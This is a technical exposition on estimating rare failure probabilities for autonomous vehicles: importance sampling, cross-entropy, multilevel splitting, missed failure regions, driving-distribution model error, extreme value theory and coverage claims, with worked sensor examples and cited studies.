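Adaptive stress testing can identify the wrong failure as most likely if its probability model is unrealistic. In the invented example, a crash that took five hesitations ranked below one caused by a single lurch because the model treated the hesitations as independent, but a real pedestrian who hesitates once may well hesitate again. If the first hesitation had a probability of 0.1 and each later one had a probability of 0.5, five in a row would have a probability of 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.006. That crash would then be about 95 times as likely as the lurch, and an engineer using the original model would have fixed the less important fault.

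Tests on the real system can correct some of these errors. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a small number of results from the target system to adjust the risk a simulator predicts, then picks further tests that are realistic and varied. On driving, robot manipulation and quadruped walking tasks, its method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. This helps most with failures the simulator misjudges, and each correction requires a test on the target system.

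### One path and the total risk

The probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failing run, as Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*. But they also warn that the search can get stuck on one failure and miss a more probable one elsewhere. The bound holds only if the search has found the most likely failure.

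Even then, the total failure probability can be much higher, as in the earlier example with 400 less likely failing runs. The gap depends partly on how finely the simulation divides time. If hesitations at any three of the five steps cause a crash, there are ten equally likely failing runs. Shorter steps would split these into many more runs, each less likely, without changing the pedestrian's actual risk.

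## Estimating the probability of rare failures

The most likely failure is one run, so a tester who wants the total failure probability needs a different method. The simplest is plain Monte Carlo simulation, which draws $n$ runs at random from the disturbance model and reports the share that fail. If the true failure probability is $P$, the typical error of this estimate, as a fraction of $P$, is

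$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nP}}.$$

An error of 10% requires $nP = 100$, or about 100 observed failures. At a failure probability of one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), 2,000 simulated runs of a commercial trucking system took about 26 hours, or 47 seconds each. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 150 years on one machine.

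### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correcting for it. The tester draws runs from a new distribution $q(\mathbf{x})$ instead of the disturbance model $p(\mathbf{x})$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int_F p(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x} = \int_F \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\, q(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x}.$$

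The last expression is an average over runs drawn from $q$, so the tester can estimate it with

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{\mathbf{x}_i \in F\}, \qquad w(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}.$$

Each failing run counts as its weight $w$, and each safe run counts as zero. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one run in 1,000 under the disturbance model, and the tester makes it brake hard in half of all runs. Each hard-braking run then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 300 of 1,000 runs end in a crash after hard braking, they contribute 300 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0006 to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every failure possible under $p$.

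The best choice of $q$ would produce only failures, in proportion to their probability:

$$q^*(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{P_{\text{fail}}} \ \text{ for } \mathbf{x} \in F, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Every run would then have the weight $P_{\text{fail}}$, and a single run would give the exact answer. But testers can't use the formula directly, because it contains the unknown $P_{\text{fail}}$ and requires knowing beforehand which disturbances cause failures. They therefore look for a $q$ close to the ideal one.

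In a simple invented example, the only disturbance is the error $X$ in a distance sensor, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $X$ exceeds 4.75, the sensor overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead by so much that the car hits it. The probability of this is about $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$.

A tester who centres the bell curve on 4.75 instead of 0 makes about half of the runs fail. The weight is

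$$w(x) = e^{4.75^2/2\, -\, 4.75x},$$

which is 0.000013 at $x = 4.75$ and about a hundredth of that at $x = 5.75$. The average over all runs, with safe ones counted as zero, comes to $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$. An error of 10% now takes about 540 runs instead of 100 million.

### The cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting

In this case the tester knew where to centre the bell curve. For a real system, a program has to find out. The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions, such as bell curves with different centres, and moves towards the member closest to $q^*$:

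1. The program draws a batch of runs from the current distribution, which at first is the disturbance model itself.
2. It ranks them by a safety score and takes the worst 10%, whether or not they are failures.
3. It fits a new distribution to these runs, using their weights. For a bell curve of fixed width, the new centre is the weighted average $\sum w_i x_i / \sum w_i$.
4. It repeats these steps until the worst 10% are all failures, then fits the distribution to the failures alone.
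5. It draws a fresh batch from the final distribution and calculates the importance sampling estimate.

In the sensor example, the worst 10% of the first batch lie above about 1.28, and their average is 1.75. With large batches, the centre then moves to about 3.3, 4.8 and 4.9. The program reaches a one-in-a-million event in four rounds without relying on one to occur by chance.

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a family of distributions. It breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones, each conditional on the one before:

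$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(\text{level } 1) \times P(\text{level } 2 \mid \text{level } 1) \times \cdots \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{last level}).$$

1. The program draws a batch of runs from the disturbance model.
2. It keeps the worst 10% and records the score that separates them from the rest. This is the first level.
3. It copies the survivors until the batch is full again.
4. It makes small random changes to each copy, so that the copies spread out. It rejects any change that makes a run safer than the current level, and accepts the others at rates that keep the batch in line with the disturbance model.
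5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches the failure threshold, then multiplies the shares.

For the sensor, the levels would be roughly 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Each step keeps a tenth of the runs, so six steps give a probability of $0.1^6$, or one in a million. Corso and colleagues note that splitting scales better to problems with many variables. But the copies need enough random changes to move away from the runs they came from, and every change requires another simulation.

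### A failure region that the samples miss

Now suppose the car also fails when $X$ is below −4.5. The sensor then reports the vehicle ahead as much too close, the car brakes hard for no reason, and the vehicle behind hits it. This second kind of failure has a probability of about $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$, so the true total probability of failure is $4.4 \times 10^{-6}$.

The tester doesn't know about this second region and draws 10,000 runs around 4.75, as before. The chance that any one run falls below −4.5 is about 1 in $10^{20}$, so the estimate stays at about $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$, with a calculated error of 2.3%. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.97 to 1.06 in a million, but the true probability is more than four times as high as the estimate.

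In theory the estimator is still correct on average, because any run that landed below −4.5 would have a weight of more than $10^{14}$, which would make up for its rarity. In practice no such run will occur, so the error calculated from the sample will leave out their contribution, and adding more runs will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The cross-entropy method and splitting can both fail in this way. If the safety score measures only the gap to the vehicle ahead, both will move towards 4.75. After the first level of splitting, every surviving run is above 1.28, and small changes can't take it across the safe middle to the other side. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved a general version of this result for a sampler centred on one of two failure regions. With any realistic number of runs, the estimate settles on the probability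 of the sampled region, and the calculated error doesn't show that the other region was missed.

In tests on a two-variable problem with two failure regions, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve underestimated the probability by about 50%, while its calculated error was mostly below 5%. Splitting underestimated it by 30% to 40%. The cross-entropy method with two bell curves did well. In the sensor example, drawing half the runs around each threshold would give a 10% error with about 690 runs, but only a tester who suspects a second region would think to do this.

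Plain Monte Carlo can serve as a check because it doesn't favour any region. In the sensor example, a million plain runs would have a 97% chance of including at least one failure below −4.5. The check needs far fewer runs than the 100 million required for a precise estimate, but it needs more as the missed failures become rarer.

### Speed-ups in driving studies

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) applied the cross-entropy method to cut-ins. They used lane changes recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan, to fit distributions for the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision. About 174,000 of these lane changes involved a slower car pulling in ahead. They tested a simulated car with hand-written cruise control and emergency braking.

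The target was an estimate within 20% of the true value at 80% confidence, which is fairly loose. For crashes, the method needed 4,020 simulated miles to reach it, compared with 47 million miles of ordinary driving. That is a speed-up of about 12,000, but much of it comes from leaving out the miles between lane changes. For conflicts, in which the automated car comes within 30 feet of the car that pulled in, importance sampling cut the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest of the speed-up for conflicts, a factor of about 170, came from skipping uneventful driving, which plain Monte Carlo simulation of lane changes would also do.

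Three variables describe each of these cut-ins. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) covers a problem with about 500 variables. The study simulated six cars on two kilometres of a Californian motorway. The system under test drove one of them, and neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers controlled the other five. The test program varied the starting positions, headings and speeds, along with 404 weights in the imitation network. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

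The gain was much smaller, with 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo. One reason is that a run's weight is a product over all the variables, so small shifts in many of them can make the weights vary greatly. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore kept the sampling distribution close to the original.

For a driving network that used laser measurements, 100,000 runs gave these estimates at the strictest threshold:

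| Method | Estimated probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 20 in a million | 14 in a million |
| Cross-entropy method | 20 in a million | 9 in a million |

Plain Monte Carlo would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match the smaller error. But that count leaves out the 500,000 runs the program used to find the sampling distribution, so the method saved runs here only if testers could reuse that distribution. They could partly reuse it, because the same settings worked for a second network that drove from camera images, and the search for the second network took only 20,000 runs.

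For the camera network, the cross-entropy estimates were lower than the plain ones at all four thresholds. At one threshold, O'Kelly and colleagues report a cross-entropy estimate of 19 in 100,000 (standard error 3) and a plain estimate of 43 in 100,000 (standard error 9). This pattern would appear if the cross-entropy method had missed a failure region. Chance could also explain it, since the four comparisons are not independent.

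*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applies adaptive importance sampling to a commercial system, Comma AI's OpenPilot. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that resembles splitting but replaces the hard levels with a penalty on safe runs that grows from round to round. The method also uses the gradient of the safety score to find changes that make a run more dangerous. A neural network reshapes the distributions from successive rounds so that they overlap more, which makes the ratio between them easier to estimate.

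The table gives the typical relative error of three methods with the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem.

| Problem | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a rocket in gusts of wind | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Driving a small car up a hill | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
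| Racing game, first network | 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, second network | 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

In the hill problem, other researchers had proved that a neural network controller succeeds from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof didn't cover, and the controller sometimes failed. The failing region was so irregularly shaped that splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo.

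The two racing networks drive from images and have almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but the first is about 2.6 times as likely to fail, meaning to end with a very low score. A developer who compared only their average scores would have missed this difference. The errors of 48% and 35% are still large, although they are less than half those of the other methods.

The largest speed-ups come from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023). In its simulations, traffic behaves normally almost all the time. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that one nearby car makes a dangerous move, such as a sudden cut-in. The weight of a run is the product of one factor per time step, and that factor is 1 for every step with normal behaviour. Long drives with many cars therefore don't produce the unstable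 weights that limited the earlier motorway study.

Training such a network is difficult because nearly all the data come from moments when no crash is possible. Feng and colleagues removed those moments, more than 99% of all time steps, and trained on the rest. The next table gives the number of tests needed for an estimate within 30% at 90% confidence.

| Simulated drive | Plain Monte Carlo | Feng and colleagues' method | Speed-up |
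|---|---|---|---|
| 400 metres, two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 25 kilometres, three-lane motorway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |

For the 400-metre drive, 234 million plain simulations gave rates similar to the method's estimates for each type of crash. This agreement is better evidence than a small calculated error, because the plain simulations could have revealed a region that the method missed. The comparison also showed that a variant of the method, which used the network's own current behaviour to collect its training data, underestimated the crash rate.

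Feng and colleagues then drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks, and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests. They estimated that plain testing would need more than 20 million tests on each track. That is too many to drive, so the two track estimates, unlike the simulation results, could not be checked against plain testing.

### Newer work on missed regions

Recent statistical work deals more directly with several failure regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of sampling distributions, so that different distributions in the mixture can cover different regions. In numerical examples, it gave accurate estimates for probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a bound on the estimate's error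 that holds with a stated confidence for a finite number of runs. Such guarantees usually need a limit on how large or variable the weights can be. The sensor example has no useful limit, because a run in the missed region would have a weight above $10^{14}$.

Some recent driving studies look for failures without estimating how often they occur. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises rare-event methods for often relying on simplified traffic models. It uses a diffusion model to generate more realistic dangerous traffic, then retrains the driving system on that traffic.

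The trucking study from the start of this section tested cut-ins and varied the error in the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Plain Monte Carlo found no collisions in 2,000 runs, so by the $3/n$ rule the failure probability is below 0.15% at 95% confidence. A diffusion-based sampler caused collisions in 3.1% of its runs, and adaptive stress testing in 94.6%. Warner and colleagues don't convert either share into a failure probability, so the true value could be anywhere from just above zero to the 0.15% bound. They also set the sensor errors at the limit of what a specification would allow, so even a precise estimate would apply to a worse sensor than one that comfortably meets the specification.

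### Upper bounds when regions may be missing

Arief and colleagues' Deep-PrAE method estimates an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. It counts every disturbance as a failure unless there is evidence from the tests that it is safe. Unexplored regions therefore raise the bound instead of being left out of the estimate.

The method relies on a condition called orthogonal monotonicity to rule out failures between the tested points. Under this condition, if a disturbance causes a failure, any disturbance that is at least as extreme in every variable must cause one too. So any disturbance that is milder in every variable than one the system handled safely is also safe. For example, if the car stops in time when the vehicle ahead brakes at 4 m/s² and the sensor reports it half a second late, it must also stop in time for any gentler braking with any shorter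 delay.

The method has two stages:

1. The program collects safe and failing runs with any search method. Each safe run clears a rectangle of milder disturbances. The program trains a neural network to separate safe from failing disturbances, then makes it stricter until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the cleared rectangles.
2. The program finds the most likely point in each part of the remaining region and centres a bell curve on it. It then uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of that whole region. The network decides which points belong to it, so this stage needs no further simulation.

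The same reasoning gives a valid bound when applied to each side of the sensor example separately. If the tester has seen safe runs at 4.6 and −4.3, everything between them is safe and everything beyond them counts as a failure. The bound is about 11 in a million, compared with a true value of 4.4 in a million. A tester who never tried anything below −1 would get a bound of about 16%, which is useless as a safety claim but makes the missing tests obvious, unlike the narrow interval around one in a million.

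Arief and colleagues tested the method on a car following a human driver whose acceleration changed at random every 4 seconds. They report that checking whether the crash probability is below 1 in 100 million would take 1,000 runs and less than seven minutes, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo. The bound had an error of about 1%, but this doesn't measure how far the bound lies above the true probability. Plain Monte Carlo never produced a crash, so they had no independent value to compare the bound with.

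The guarantee also requires normally distributed disturbances, though Arief and colleagues expect it to extend to mixtures of normal distributions and to other distributions in which extreme values are very rare. Monotonicity is harder to satisfy. It is plausible for braking and sensor delay, but even the car-following test, in which the car used a hand-written rule, only came close to meeting it.

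A learned perception system can easily violate the condition. TaxiNet, a network that steered an aircraft along a runway, failed about 1,350 to 1,500 metres from the start, where another runway crosses, and did better further on. If distance along the runway were one of the variables, a safe run at 1,800 metres would wrongly imply that the crossing was safe too, and the upper bound could be too low.

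## How failure rates depend on the assumed driving distribution

Even a perfect sampling method only estimates the failure probability under an assumed distribution of disturbances. Call this distribution $P$, and call the distribution that the vehicle will really meet $P^*$. If $F$ is the set of disturbances that cause a failure, the error of an estimate has two parts:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} - P^*(F) = \underbrace{\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} - P(F)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{P(F) - P^*(F)}_{\text{model error}}.$$

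More runs reduce the sampling error, and importance sampling reduces it faster. Neither changes the model error, because the runs contain no information about real traffic beyond what the tester put into $P$. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) argues that a simulation can estimate accident rates accurately only if its traffic has the same distribution as real traffic. The confidence interval of an accelerated test normally covers only sampling error.

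### A small error in the spread

In the earlier example, the distance sensor causes a crash when its error exceeds 4.75. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the failure rate was 1.0 in a million. If the real standard deviation is 1.1, the true rate is 7.9 in a million. Another million runs with the standard deviation still set to 1 would make the first estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true rate.

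The two distributions look similar in ordinary driving. Errors larger than 1 in either direction make up 32% of measurements under the first and 36% under the second. With 100 independent measurements, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 7%, so a tester could easily miss the difference. Several hundred would usually reveal it, but estimating the failure rate requires far more precision. A 1% error in the standard deviation changes the rate by about a quarter, so estimating the rate to within 10% requires about 28,000 independent measurements. Readings taken a fraction of a second apart on the same drive aren't independent.

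This calculation also assumes that the curve is normal. Suppose that one measurement in 1,000 is taken when spray hits the sensor, and that these measurements have a standard deviation of 2. The overall standard deviation rises by only 0.15%, but the failure rate rises almost tenfold, to 9.8 in a million. In 10,000 measurements, the tester would expect 28 errors larger than 3 instead of 27, a difference too small to notice.

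### Few observations where crashes happen

Traffic recordings have the same problem. The highD motorway collection contains 110,000 vehicle trajectories, typically 420 metres long, which add up to about 29,000 miles. At two crashes per million miles, that distance would include 0.06 crashes on average. Anyone fitting a distribution to the collection therefore has to extrapolate to the conditions that cause crashes.

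De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, measured how much this matters for a simple hand-written cruise control with no human to intervene. Their data covered 63 hours of driving on one 50-kilometre route. They estimated the uncertainty from limited data by bootstrapping, which means drawing new data sets at random from the recorded events, refitting the distribution to each and recalculating the crash probability. They estimated the uncertainty from limited simulation with the usual formula for importance sampling.

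| Scenario | Recorded events | Crash probability per event | Standard error from limited data | Standard error from 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slows down | 1,300 | 0.73% | 0.15% | 0.013% |
| Cut-in | 297 | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.009% |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 291 | 0.92% | 0.51% | 0.013% |

The uncertainty from limited data was 11 to 38 times as large as the uncertainty from limited simulation. After about 37 hours, the recording car, driving at 100 km/h, approached a vehicle ahead that was going 41 km/h. Adding this single event to the data produced a visible peak in the estimated risk.

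Bootstrapping can itself understate the uncertainty, because it only reuses recorded events. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) tested it on sums of random quantities. When the quantities had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve, bootstrapping vastly understated the uncertainty, even when the number of observations approached the inverse of the target probability (nearly a million observations for a one-in-a-million event). Light-tailed problems needed much less data.

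### The choice of tail

Two reasonable ways of fitting a distribution to the same driving data can give very different estimated crash rates. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) applied two methods to 2,916 cut-ins from the highD dataset and kept the system under test the same. Kernel density estimation puts a small bell curve on every recorded cut-in and adds the curves up. A normalizing flow is a neural network trained to reshape a normal distribution until it fits the data. The estimated collision probability was roughly 40 times as high with kernel density estimation as with the normalizing flow.

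It was unclear from the data which was right. The flow fit held-out cut-ins better overall, but the kernel method fit the most extreme ones at least as well. A developer who followed the usual practice of choosing the better overall fit would have reported the lower risk.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, changed the tail directly. They trained a network to predict each vehicle's next acceleration and its standard deviation, then modelled how far real drivers departed from the prediction. Under their power law, the probability of a departure larger than $\sigma$ standard deviations is

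$$\delta(\sigma) = \left(1 + \frac{|\sigma|}{a}\right)^{1/k}, \quad a > 0,\ k < 0.$$

With a normal distribution, simulated human traffic had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, although the real rate of about two per million miles would have produced about 71. With a power law, the simulated crash rate was 3.1 per million miles.

This is strong evidence that the normal model was wrong, but weaker evidence that the power law is right. The reported test statistic corresponds to about four crashes, so the 3.1 could be off by a factor of about three either way. The comparison may also make the normal distribution look worse than it should. According to the fitted curve for one intersection, 16% of sideways accelerations were more than five predicted standard deviations from the prediction. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values over five of its own standard deviations from its mean,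 so the network must have predicted too small a spread there.

### Parameters that vary together

Testers often simplify $P$ by treating parameters as independent and multiplying their probabilities. If 1% of cut-ins have a very small gap and 1% have a very high closing speed, independence implies that one in 10,000 has both. But if impatient drivers cause both, so that a tenth of the small-gap cut-ins also have a high closing speed, the true figure is one in 1,000. Assuming independence can also overestimate how often the two occur together, because careful drivers leave more room when the speeds differ.

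*Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) examines a related problem, the chance that a connected car suffers both a safety failure and a security failure. In one case, assuming a correlation of 0.65 instead of independence more than doubled the joint probability, while assuming a correlation of −0.65 cut it by more than 90%.

Very large data sets make it possible to model how scenario parameters vary together. In *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models*, Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues (2025) used about 18 million events in which a vehicle braked ahead of a Mercedes-Benz customer's car. They fitted each parameter's distribution separately from the dependence between parameters. Which of their two best models performed better depended on the scenario. But the cars send a report only when an assistance system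 detects a critical situation, so the data cover only critical braking events. A tester would still need to know how often such events occur per mile.

### Other roads and other reactions

A distribution fitted in one place may not hold in another. Chen and colleagues' fitted curves for two of the German motorway sites in highD give similar rates for how often drivers depart from the prediction by more than five standard deviations (1.4% and 1.6% of the time), but the rates beyond 20 standard deviations differ fifteenfold (0.01% and 0.16%). The highD recordings also date from 2017 and 2018, so they can't reflect later changes in vehicles or driving habits.

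The type of driving data can matter as much as where it was collected. Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, turned everyday highD driving into simulated rear-end crashes by assuming that the following driver was asleep. They compared these with reconstructed crashes from the German GIDAS database. Both sources cover German motorways, but the impact speeds differed substantially, both with and without automatic emergency braking. The everyday recordings contained far fewer cases of a driver catching up with slower traffic at high speed. Olleja and colleagues conclude that crashes generated only from small amounts of everyday driving are of little use for assessing emergency braking systems. Near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American driving study, matched the real crashes better in time to collision but not in impact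 speed.

People may also drive differently around automated cars. If an automated car brakes earlier than a human would, the driver behind faces a situation that is rare in recordings of human traffic, so a model fitted to those recordings has little data for predicting the reaction. $P$ then depends partly on the system under test. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo simulated what would have happened if its safety drivers had not taken over. It acknowledged that other road users might have reacted differently than in the simulation, so some simulated collisions might not have happened and some simulated near misses might have been collisions.

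### The realism of learned traffic models

Neural networks trained on recorded traffic could capture some of these reactions. The best-known measure of their realism is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to *ECoSim* (2026), a model must simulate 32 possible 8-second futures for each recorded scene, with up to 128 road users. The score, from 0 to 1, reflects how probable the real movements are under those futures. It combines measures of speed and acceleration, distances and collisions, and staying on the road. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that collisions carry extra weight.

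SUMO, a traffic simulator based on hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the benchmark in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). A learned model in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) scored 0.7145 on the 2025 version, and trailed the leading models most on collisions and leaving the road. A higher score doesn't guarantee more realistic crashes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755 and one trained mainly by driving against copies of itself scored 0.725, but the higher-scoring model had a worse collision rate.

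The benchmark can't measure crash rates at the level safety claims need. Its test set has about 45,000 scenes, or 100 hours of traffic. Even if every scene contained 128 cars driving at 30 miles per hour, human drivers who crash twice per million miles would average fewer than one crash across the whole set. Some developers also train on the benchmark score, as in *RLFTSim* (2026), which makes a high score weaker evidence of realism in anything the score doesn't measure.

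Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use crash statistics as well as driving data because driving data alone don't give the right crash rates. Each simulated driver has a small probability of temporarily overlooking a nearby vehicle. Liu and colleagues adjust the probabilities of different human errors until the simulated frequency of each crash type is close to the recorded frequency. This corrects an error in crash rates that the benchmark would hardly detect. However, different mixtures of human errors could produce the same crash totals among human drivers but pose different dangers to an automated car.

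### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory offers a principled way to extrapolate a tail. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the tester picks a high threshold $u$ and fits a curve only to the values above it:

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. The power law of Chen and colleagues has the same form, with the threshold at zero.

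For a wide class of distributions, the approximation becomes exact as the threshold rises, but a higher threshold leaves fewer data. Suppose the tester of the distance sensor sets $u = 2$ and finds $\beta = 0.373$, the average amount by which normal errors above 2 exceed 2. The estimated failure rate is 14 in a million as $\xi$ approaches 0. It is 91 in a million with $\xi = 0.1$ and 0.04 in a million with $\xi = -0.1$. Even with about 4,400 measurements, which would give 100 values above the threshold, the standard error of $\xi$ would be about 0.1.

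Huang and colleagues found that extreme value theory improved on plain bootstrapping but could introduce its own bias. Its estimate of the tail's heaviness was useful as a warning that the tester needed more data. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (2023) reports an experiment with light-tailed data in which upper bounds from the peaks-over-threshold method covered the true probability in only 65% of trials, well below the intended confidence level.

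### Sensitivity analysis and worst-case bounds

A tester can also find out how much the answer changes under other distributions. This needs no new simulation. The tester keeps the runs from an importance sampling estimate and replaces the density $p$ with an alternative, $p'$. Each failing run then has the weight $p'(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$, each safe run still counts as zero, and the average over all runs is the new estimate.

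In the sensor example, the tester could also use the runs drawn around 4.75 to estimate the failure rate for a standard deviation of 1.1, which is 7.9 in a million. The method works only if the original runs cover the failures that matter under $p'$, and the tester can check only the alternatives they think of.

Worst-case bounds replace a few alternatives with a whole set of distributions. A common choice is every distribution within a distance $\eta$ of $P$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

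$$\mathcal{U}_\eta = \left\{P' : \int p'(\mathbf{x}) \ln\frac{p'(\mathbf{x})}{p(\mathbf{x})}\, d\mathbf{x} \le \eta\right\}.$$

If $P$ gives failure a small probability $r$, the highest failure probability $r'$ in the set solves

$$r' \ln\frac{r'}{r} + (1-r')\ln\frac{1-r'}{1-r} = \eta.$$

For the sensor, a set just large enough to include the normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.1 has $\eta \approx 0.0097$. The highest failure probability in that set is 0.15%, about 1,500 times the original estimate, whereas the wider normal curve raises the estimate only about eightfold. The bound is so high because the set also contains distributions that move probability into the failure region, even if that is physically implausible.

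Real applications can give equally wide ranges. In a NASA engineering challenge, *Model Calibration via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) found that the probability that a design would violate at least one requirement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.82.

A worst-case bound can still be too low. If $P$ gives an event zero probability, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights, so does every distribution in $\mathcal{U}_\eta$. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) shows that for a family of related distance measures, the tail of the assumed model still influences the tail of the worst case. Sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, can include events that $P$ excludes. Someone has to choose the size of either kind of set, and data with few extreme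 events are a poor guide.

### Comparing two systems under one distribution

Developers sometimes claim only that one system is safer than another in the same simulated traffic, without giving absolute failure rates. Errors in $P$ cancel in this comparison only if they change both systems' failure rates by about the same factor. For example, if $P$ makes every failure ten times too rare, the ratio of the two rates is still correct. The following invented extension of the sensor example illustrates this condition.

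| System | Cause of failure | Failures per million, standard deviation 1 | Failures per million, standard deviation 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sensor error above 4.75 | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| B | Sensor error above 4.5 | 3.4 | 21 |
| C | Sudden braking by another driver | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A is safer than B under both distributions, with B's failure rate 3.3 times A's under the first and 2.7 times A's under the second. But A fails a third as often as C under the first distribution and more than twice as often under the second.

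Driver assistance research has found a similar difference. In 2017, Bärgman, Boda and Dozza re-simulated 34 rear-end crashes from SHRP2 with different models of driver behaviour. The share of crashes that a collision warning prevented varied greatly between conceptually different models, because a warning works only if the driver reacts. The choice of model hardly affected the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Any comparison of how many crashes the two systems prevent therefore depends on the driver model.

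Comparisons of failure rates are most trustworthy when both versions of a system fail in the same situations. This may hold after a small repair to hand-written software, but retraining a neural network can make it fail in different situations, as happened with the taxiing network TaxiNet.

Comparing a simulated car's crash rate with recorded human crash rates is still an absolute claim, because the human figure doesn't come from $P$. *TeraSim* (2025) reports 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, compared with 1.86 per million miles for human drivers. Even if the simulated traffic made crashes 40 times too frequent, Autoware would still crash more than 50 times as often as a human. But if a system's estimated rate were half the human rate, an error as large as the one caused by a 10% change in the sensor's spread would be enough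 to reverse the conclusion.

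## What a coverage claim means

Developers who don't trust their traffic model enough to report a failure rate can report coverage instead. Coverage measures how much of a defined set of conditions, situations or requirements the tests have exercised. UN rules for automated driving use the phrase "reasonable coverage", but "coverage" has at least six meanings, and the same tests can score high on one and very low on another.

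| Set that the tests cover | What full coverage implies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Every requirement has at least one test | The test may be too lenient, or run only in easy conditions |
| ODD conditions | Every listed road type, weather and so on occurred in some test | The list may be too coarse, or conditions may cause a failure only together |
| Parameter combinations | Every chosen combination of chosen values ran | The failure may lie between the values, or need more conditions at once |
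| Situations met during runs | Every listed situation actually arose around the vehicle | It may have arisen only once, in a mild form |
| Code or neurons | Every line ran, or every neuron was active in some test | The same lines and neurons may give a wrong answer to another input |
| Probability mass | The scenario types seen so far make up nearly all future traffic | The vehicle may fail on a type already seen, or the rare remainder may cause most crashes |

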